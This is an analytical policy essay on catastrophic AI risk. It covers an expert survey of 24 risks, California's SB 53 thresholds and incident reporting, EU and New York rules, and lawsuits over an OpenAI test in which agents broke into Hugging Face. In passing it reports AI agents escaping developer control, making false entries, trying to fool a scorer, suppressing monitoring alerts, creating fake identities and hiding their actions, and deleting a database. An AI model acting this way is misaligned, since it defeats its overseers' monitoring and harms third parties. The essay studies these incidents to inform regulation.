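Some agents can already operate laboratory equipment. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. The data scientist Stephen Turner points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) that people built and stocked the laboratory, stepped in when some equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. The experiments used only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and did not test whether beginners could do dangerous work.

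If laboratories like this become common, customers will need less skill, and the physical limit on copying will loosen a little. But customers would still depend on the owner of the machines, who can check each request before running it. Nobody can make that check when an attacker can do the work alone.

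## What 272 experts expect by 2030

Trials can measure how much AI helps with one step of an attack, but nobody can run a trial of a whole catastrophe, so for that we have only people's estimates. Saeri and colleagues collected one of the most detailed sets by asking experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do between late 2025 and late 2030. Their best-known result is that, by the experts' estimates, 18 of the risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

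### How the survey worked

Saeri's team, from the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues, and reading the reasons clears up misunderstandings. The method doesn't guarantee that the group is right, since people who read the same bad argument may all be persuaded by it.

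The first round took place in September 2025 and the other two in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk.

The 24 risks include discrimination, environmental harm, and weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

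They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

### The chances of catastrophe

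The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity, plus the two categories closest to the behaviour of AI agents.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
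| Misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's) | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |
| Multi-agent risks | Above 5% | 5 to 10% |

The 17% for misalignment is the 9% estimate with mitigations plus the eight points that mitigations took off. The ranges in the last two rows follow from the findings that, with mitigations, every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe and only five stayed above 10%. The other two of those five were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

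The experts evidently thought ordinary precautions would help a lot, since they cut their figures for dangerous capabilities, weapons and misalignment by nearly half. But that is their opinion of unspecified policies, and they were not asked which measures would work. Saeri and colleagues add that the highest figures may have fallen furthest partly because they had the most room to fall.

An outcome could count as catastrophic in these estimates without killing anyone, if it cost $100 billion or led to a total surveillance state or a global breakdown of trust. Axios described the harm more narrowly in its summary of the top results, which put the chance at one in five of something "that could kill millions". MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied if several types of harm were possible. Two experts might therefore both have given 20%, one because of a pandemic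 and the other because of expensive cyberattacks that killed nobody.

The categories are also broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons used by armies. One expert argued that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war. The 21.0% for this category therefore isn't an estimate of the chance of a biological attack, nor is the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

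### Most of the weight is on smaller harm

Even for dangerous capabilities, the experts put nearly four-fifths of their points below catastrophe. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, the average severity for that risk was 3.49. Removing the catastrophic points leaves an average of

(3.49 − 0.215 × 5) ÷ 0.785 ≈ 3.1

This is close to level 3, "substantial", which means up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Some of the rest went to "severe" and some to the two lowest levels, so the experts were quite unsure how bad the harm would be.

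Several of the experts' written comments describe scaled harm. One expert thought that the next five years were more likely to bring a growing number of narrow agents, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement, than a single superintelligence. In that case, the expert wrote, many small misalignments would do economic and social damage. Another described a coding agent deleting a company's database and imagined the same mistake in an aviation authority's passenger records. Both were commenting on misalignment, a category that many readers would associate only with AI takeover.

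The survey's separate category for multi-agent risks covers agents that conflict, collude or trigger failures in one another. One expert expected society to depend so heavily on millions of agents that nobody could turn them off to find out what had gone wrong. Another thought that groups of agents mainly made other risks worse. If many experts shared that view, they probably counted some of the danger from large numbers of agents under cyberattacks or misalignment instead.

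At least one of the milder forecasts, the one for fraud, already looks too low. Fraud was not among the five most severe risks, so its average severity was at most 3.44, the figure for false information in fifth place. But the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 alone, mostly from fraud, were already "severe", or level 4. An expert who expected similar losses each year and added them up over five years should have put every point on level 4 or 5. For the average to be that low, the group must have put at least 19% of its points on levels below 4.

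The experts answered before the FBI published its total, and some may have underestimated the losses. Others may have been thinking of single events, because MIT FutureTech asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" without saying whether to add up many small losses.

### Why forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for precisely defined events, and organisers can later score the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in such tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues' own figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high.

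Much of this gap could come from different definitions of catastrophe. The tournament counted events that killed about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, whereas the survey's threshold was 1 million deaths or $100 billion. Most events that kill a million people would kill far fewer than 800 million.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the whole 21.5% referred to deaths and that the chance of exceeding a death toll fell with the square root of the toll, which is roughly the pattern for wars between states. Then

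chance of more than D deaths = 21.5% × √(1 million ÷ D)

If the chance falls with the square root of the death toll, then for 800 million deaths it falls to about 1/28 of its starting value, or about 0.8%, which is still a little over twice the tournaments' highest figure. If it falls in direct proportion to the death toll, it is about 0.03%, which is within the tournaments' range. Someone could therefore consistently agree with both the survey and the tournaments.

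This calculation is only an illustration, because the survey also counts financial and intangible harms, and nobody knows how much of the 21.5% concerned deaths. If a quarter of it did, the square-root rule would give about a 0.2% chance of 800 million deaths.

The shape of the curve is also a guess, and it depends on the kind of catastrophe. A cyberattack on power grids might kill a thousand people or a million, and higher death tolls would be steadily less likely. A full AI takeover might kill nearly everyone or very few. If most of the experts' 21.5% referred to an event that would kill billions, raising the threshold from 1 million to 800 million deaths would hardly lower that figure, and the experts' forecast would differ greatly from the tournaments' forecasts.

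The tournament also asked about AI as a whole, while the 21.5% figure is for one risk out of 24, which makes the gap harder to explain. Its participants answered before ChatGPT was released and thought most of the danger lay further in the future. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from the tournament of roughly a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century.

They also write that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". Their example is a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is weak support for an estimate of 21.5%, because a forecast of about 2% would also count as agreement.

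The threshold matters just as much for what people conclude from the survey. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk-management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, who directs the group, compares AI with nuclear power and aviation and describes the findings as "a call to arms".

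That is a fair conclusion if the catastrophe is a million deaths. Even if the experts' estimates were ten times too high, no regulator would accept a 2% chance of so many deaths from a power station. The conclusion is weaker if the catastrophe is $100 billion of damage, which Hurricane Harvey in 2017 and Hurricane Ian in 2022 each exceeded. A 10% chance of such a loss would justify spending a good deal on prevention, but countries already live with comparable risks.

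### Who answered, and how

Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than other experts. The researchers invited 826 people, either directly or through colleagues' referrals, and 163 took part. Most of the rest of the panel presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form.

The effect of self-selection could be modest. Suppose half of all experts would put a given risk at 30% and half at 5%, so the true average is 17.5%. If the more worried half were twice as likely to take part, the survey's average would be 21.7%. A bias of this size would matter when comparing two risks a few points apart, but it could not account for most of a sixtyfold gap.

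Experts also rated their own fields, and people who study a danger may overrate it. One part of the survey avoids this problem by having all 272 experts choose, from the full list of 24 risks, up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%. These risks evidently worry people outside the fields concerned, though the answers don't show how likely those people think they are. The experts also didn't reach a consensus, as nearly three-quarters left even the top choice off their lists.

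The experts disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. The intervals in the table show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, and they would shrink if more people answered, even if they disagreed just as much. About 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities. With that many people, an interval of 16.9 to 26.4% implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average of 21.5%. Since nobody can answer below zero, a minority with very high estimates must have pulled the average up, and the typical expert probably gave a lower figure.

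The answer format may have raised the low figures. People who divide points among options tend to give each option something, and someone with no opinion might give each of the five severity levels 20 points. The experts as a group did not do this, since equal shares would have given every risk an average severity of 3.0. But the tendency to give every level something might help explain why they gave even exposure to toxic content at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place. The average would reach 5% if a quarter of them gave the top level 20 points and the rest gave it none.

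It is also hard to decide which harm AI has caused. One expert asked whether to count all the harm that occurs when people use AI, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. For example, a kidney test that underestimates how ill some patients are may lead to deaths, but the realistic alternative might be an expensive test that those patients never get. As AI spreads into hospitals, banks and armies, it will play some part in most disasters, so counting all the harm could give a high probability of an AI catastrophe even if AI made nothing worse.

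### One disaster under several headings

The 24 risks overlap, so a single disaster can count several times. If a company rushes out a poorly tested model, no regulator stops it, and the model helps someone attack a power grid, that one event could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. Some experts made their estimates this way. One raised their estimate for competitive dynamics after deciding that quite severe disasters could start with companies cutting corners on safety. Another put governance failure at 40% because it leads directly to other harms.

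The headline of 18 risks above 10% therefore does not mean 18 separate ways for the world to suffer a catastrophe. Treating them as independent, with exactly 10% each, would give a chance of at least one catastrophe of

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If instead every catastrophe also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the chance would be only 21.5%. The survey can't narrow this range because Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. In its announcement, MIT Sloan also warns against combining the figures. For comparison with the tournaments, one question about all AI risks together would have been more useful than several of the 24 categories.

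### Forecasts and events since the survey

The experts finished answering in November 2025, so they did not know about Claude Mythos Preview, the attack on Hugging Face or the surge in hacking in October 2026. Axios discussed the survey alongside the Hugging Face attack, which happened after the experts had answered.

It isn't obvious how those events would have changed the experts' estimates. Estimates for misalignment might well have risen after the Hugging Face attack, even though it did little damage. One expert had assumed that by 2030 leading models would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. By May 2026, according to METR, agents could already finish easily checked projects of that length, though perhaps not reliably. But companies have also added monitoring and other protections since the survey, so the world has moved some way from "business as usual".

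Newer forecasts don't replace the survey's figures. Cotra's prediction for February 2027 is about what agents will be able to do, and the technology companies' August warning about cyberattacks included no probabilities. Asking the same people the same questions again would show much more clearly how much the events of 2026 changed expert opinion.

Past forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2030, and the median superforecaster around 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In Active Site's laboratory trial, forecasters expected about five times as many beginners with AI to succeed as actually did. Forecasters in these cases underestimated what AI could do by itself and overestimated how much it would help people do physical tasks. If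 that pattern holds more widely, the survey's experts may have expected dangerous abilities too late and the resulting deaths too early. But two cases are weak evidence. The survey's panel also has no forecasting record, and Saeri and colleagues say it may be less well calibrated than a panel of proven forecasters.

Fifteen of the 60 months have passed without any known disaster on that scale from dangerous capabilities, but it is too early to tell whether the experts' estimate of 21.5% was too high. If the estimate were exactly right and the risk were spread evenly over the five years, the chance of no such disaster by now would be about 94% (0.785^0.25). It would be higher if the risk grows as AI improves.

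## Laws that set a threshold for catastrophe

A law can oblige companies to act on the risk of catastrophe, but its drafters have to decide how large a danger must be before a company has any duties. California did this in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

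### What California counts as catastrophic

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward that amount. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

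This threshold is much lower than the expert survey's. A loss of $1 billion is only "severe" on the survey's scale, and 51 serious injuries are "substantial".

But the "single incident" requirement excludes most scaled harm. The AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 came from thousands of separate complaints, so they would not have counted even if they had been ten times as large. Carlini's billion dollars of small losses would not count either, unless someone could trace them to one event.

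The list of causes leaves out some accidents too. If an agent sent out a faulty update like CrowdStrike's and caused $5 billion of damage, that could well be a single incident, but the agent would not have attacked anyone, committed a crime or helped to make a weapon. A lawyer would have to argue that the agent had evaded its user's control, which is hard if the user had told it to send updates.

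The definition determines what companies must look for. Each large developer must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in this group. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations.

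In February 2026 a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the act, alleging that OpenAI had broken the safety commitments in its own plan when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan 2026, Fortune). The accusation did not involve an accident. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

### What a company must report

A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The act lists four kinds of incident:

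1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would not have to report the theft as the first kind until somebody was hurt. The act's whistleblower section has its own definition of the same term, under which property damage is enough.

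The law exempts behaviour during evaluations only from the fourth category, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit that kind of deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but the law's exemption is narrower. If an agent escaped from a test and injured someone, the developer would have to report it.

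The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so it could only fall into the fourth category. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's requirements soon after the attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but outsiders didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the exemption probably didn't apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking against practice targets and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was small and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. They concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report.

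The state agreed at a legislative hearing on 10 August, where Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". But he spoke about two weeks before the outside investigation came out. Its findings about false entries and attempts to fool the scorer strengthen the case that the incident involved deception. The case for increased risk is also stronger than it looked in July, because the agents had evaded their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, two of the behaviours in the act's definition. The attack fell short of that definition only in the size of the harm, and the fourth category depends on what an incident shows about future risk. It is still doubtful that OpenAI had to report the attack, but the question is closer than Snow's answer suggests.

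An incident OpenAI disclosed in October may fit the fourth category better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the company had discovered that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this by deception during ordinary work, the exemption for evaluations would not apply. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported the incident to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised summary of these reports is not due until 2027.

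### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. But Arnold and Llerena point out that New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. New York's law will therefore require faster reporting of the same small set of incidents.

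New York once had a broader definition. National Law Review describes a list that included the escape of model weights and a critical failure of technical controls. That list appears to predate the March 2026 amendments. The failure of OpenAI's test environment would have been much easier to fit under that wording.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage "systemic" risks, meaning roughly those that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

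The code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of incident. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. A company must report even a single death, or a serious breach that hurt nobody, whether or not the model deceived its developer.

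The Act doesn't apply, though, to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The main legal question about the July attack in Europe is now how far that exclusion extends.

### Four events under the rules

The table applies the California act and the EU code to four events. The espionage campaign took place before the California act came into force in January 2026, so that row shows how the act would apply to a similar campaign now. The results under New York's law would be the same as under California's because the definitions match.

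| Event | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Reportable in California? | Reportable under the EU code? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's deleted database | No, the loss was far too small | No | Probably not. Doubtful: lost data might count as serious harm to property | PocketOS and its customers, unless a contract or court shifts the loss |
| Chinese espionage campaign | No, on the damage known | No, Claude did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach. Doubtful: depends on how serious the few break-ins were | The organisations attacked |
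| Hugging Face break-in | No, nobody was hurt and the loss was far too small | Doubtful: the state says no | Probably, as a serious breach. Doubtful: the research exclusion may apply | Hugging Face for its repairs, unless OpenAI compensates it |
| UK institute's test | No, there was no known harm | No, the agent deceived outsiders and not Anthropic | Probably not, since the attack failed | AISI and the maintainer, in lost time |

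Even if the espionage campaign had done enormous damage, it might still have fallen outside California's definition, which covers cyberattacks without "meaningful human oversight". IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that Claude carried out most of the operations by itself, but that people gave it direction and oversight. The spies approved each main stage, which arguably counts as meaningful oversight. An attack that people direct more closely can therefore fall outside the definition even if it does more damage than one that falls within it.

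The UK test is a clearer case. Mythos 5 created fake identities and hid what it had done. The fourth category seems meant for this kind of conduct, but it covers only deception of the developer.

None of these rules compensates victims. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act, and IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, notes that private parties cannot sue under it. But SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place, and most legal action so far has relied on them.

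### Ordinary law below the threshold

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he relied on two older parts of state law. Neither requires 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

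The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

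The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim. To prove deception, Bonta mainly needs to show that OpenAI's public statements didn't match what it knew, and the gap between 80 incidents and 27 would help him if the figures are right. To prove nuisance, he must show that the company interfered with the public at large, but the attack did little damage outside two companies. Boone reports that Bonta argues OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure and institutions at risk. So the nuisance claim depends partly on fear of a much larger event, even though the law sets no threshold for catastrophe.

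The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a million misled Californians, the total would be $5 billion. The requests for court orders and the surrender of profits may matter more, since a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. The penalties would go to public funds and not to Hugging Face.

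Other states had begun questioning OpenAI before California sued. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, wrongly describes the July model as one that OpenAI had "released". The company never meant to release the research model that ran most of the agents. The mistake matters because many AI rules impose duties when a developer releases a model, and this attack came out of internal testing.

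The US Federal Trade Commission is also using its long-standing authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission was investigating possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. It doesn't need to show that anyone came close to a catastrophe, but it must connect what the companies did to their treatment of consumers. That connection is easier to show for a misleading safety promise than for an attack on another company's servers.

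On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly starting that month. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July attack happened about three weeks before the Commission gained that power, and OpenAI could raise this in its defence.

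*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act doesn't apply to such testing because of its research exclusion. Their argument is stronger for OpenAI's research model, which was never on the market, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents and had a public version. The Commission could answer that an attack on another company's live servers is no longer research, or that it counts as "testing in real-world conditions". The second answer is harder to defend, because the Act uses that phrase for trials that someone has deliberately set up outside a laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. A court may have to settle the matter.

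If the lawyers are right, a company would have fewer duties under the Act while testing a model with its safeguards off than after selling it with them on. European laws on hacking and data protection would still apply. Europe has also been affected. According to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May.

### Liability or approval before release

In July the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* mentioned a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would require developers of leading models to disclose risks. By December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three is law, but all would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let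 the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

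Requiring approval before release is best suited to dangers that come from customers, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. The regulator could stop the release before anyone had access. But this requirement would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was not trying to release the research model. It might even increase the amount of dangerous testing, since companies would have to show a regulator what their models can do, and the July agents escaped from a test of that kind.

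Liability has no such gap, because it applies wherever the harm starts. Under the SAFE AI Act's approach, Hugging Face could seek its costs from OpenAI without showing that the attack was nearly a catastrophe. It may already be able to sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. The Act's approach fits the other events less well. The Chinese spies intended their attacks, so the developer might owe nothing for them. PocketOS was using the agent itself, so it might not count as a third party.

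Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It would therefore have reason to spend on prevention only a twentieth of what the danger justifies. The incentive is about right for ordinary accidents, because the company can pay for them in full.

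This is a good argument for using liability for small and medium harms and inspection or approval for the largest. The SAFE AI Act draft contains some of each, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### How high should the bar be?

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were hypothetical. Wiener then wrote SB 53, a less strict bill that required neither, and Newsom signed it.

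Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. It might have made the attack less likely, because auditors could have asked why OpenAI kept running tests after the warnings in May and June. The shutdown requirement would probably have made less difference, since OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. Two of the signatories, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they don't regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thinks regulation works better at the federal level.

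Supporters of a high threshold want to learn more before regulating heavily. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as starting with structured transparency and building evidence for later rules without freezing a useful technology. A high threshold also spares companies from reporting every minor fault. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

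The volume of reports is a concern because AI companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of problematic episodes in September. If companies had to report 20,000 a year and an official spent an hour on each, the state would need about 11 full-time staff. If each report took a full working day, it would need about 90. Eleven is manageable, but many of the reports would describe failed attempts that teach officials little.

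A high threshold for reports prevents the state from gathering the evidence it is waiting for. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies have to report only huge losses or deaths, the government will mostly hear about events it already knows of. The fourth category is meant to catch warnings, but a company must first decide that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen. Finding that out would often take an investigation, yet the report is supposed to help officials decide whether to investigate. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what the state will do with the reports it does receive.

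Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report briefly on anything unexpected that reveals advanced hacking or biological abilities or a failure of safety measures. They would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. Companies could combine less urgent incidents into periodic, anonymised reports. A low reporting threshold could discourage companies from looking for problems they would have to disclose, so Arnold and Llerena also want minimum requirements for risk assessments.

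The proposal separates two uses of a threshold that SB 53 combines. A high bar makes sense for deciding which dangers a company must plan for, because planning takes a lot of work and the largest dangers deserve most of it. It makes much less sense for a short report about something that has already gone wrong. A report on the Hugging Face attack would have taken OpenAI very little work compared with the investigation it carried out anyway.

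OpenAI has since moved closer to the critics' position. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His office says SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. But the yearly review the act requires, first due by 1 January 2027, covers only the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It doesn't require anyone to reconsider what counts as a catastrophe or which incidents companies must report.

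## Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harm?

Some critics think catastrophic AI risk gets too much attention, at the expense of people AI is harming now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) urged policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent dangers, especially as funding tightened.

The essay also relied on a forecast that general intelligence was remote, and it found "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That forecast now looks wrong, since by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies were warning that their employers might be close to automating AI research. But even if the danger is closer than Brookings thought, a government with little money still has to choose what to spend it on.

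Brookings wanted to postpone most work on catastrophe. A 2023 editorial in Nature had gone further, suggesting that even talking about catastrophe is a hindrance. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

### A test with news headlines

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

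The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows the effect of the same headlines on people's views of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The P values are adjusted for the large number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
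| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger. The third experiment's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% range from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42 but not a small one. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

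Hoes and Gilardi are therefore justified in saying that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years. People can also rate every danger highly, whereas a ministry that hires a biosecurity specialist may have to do without a fraud investigator.

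Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harm as well.

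### Budgets and lawmakers' time

Whether work on catastrophic risk takes resources from work on present harm depends partly on whether total resources grow. Suppose an agency has 100 people working on AI, ten of them on catastrophic risk, and an alarming incident leads it to raise that ten to 40. With no new posts, the number working on everything else falls from 90 to 60. If the government responds to the incident by funding 50 new posts, that number rises to 110.

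Testing the claim would require counting spending, staff and legislation by the harm each addresses, before and after a surge of concern about catastrophe. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts policies by type of harm, which would be a start, but there doesn't seem to be a published count of money or staff time by type of harm. US state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024, the year of the fight over SB 1047, and passed dozens of them. They evidently still considered other AI bills during that fight, but the total doesn't show what those bills covered or how much time each received.

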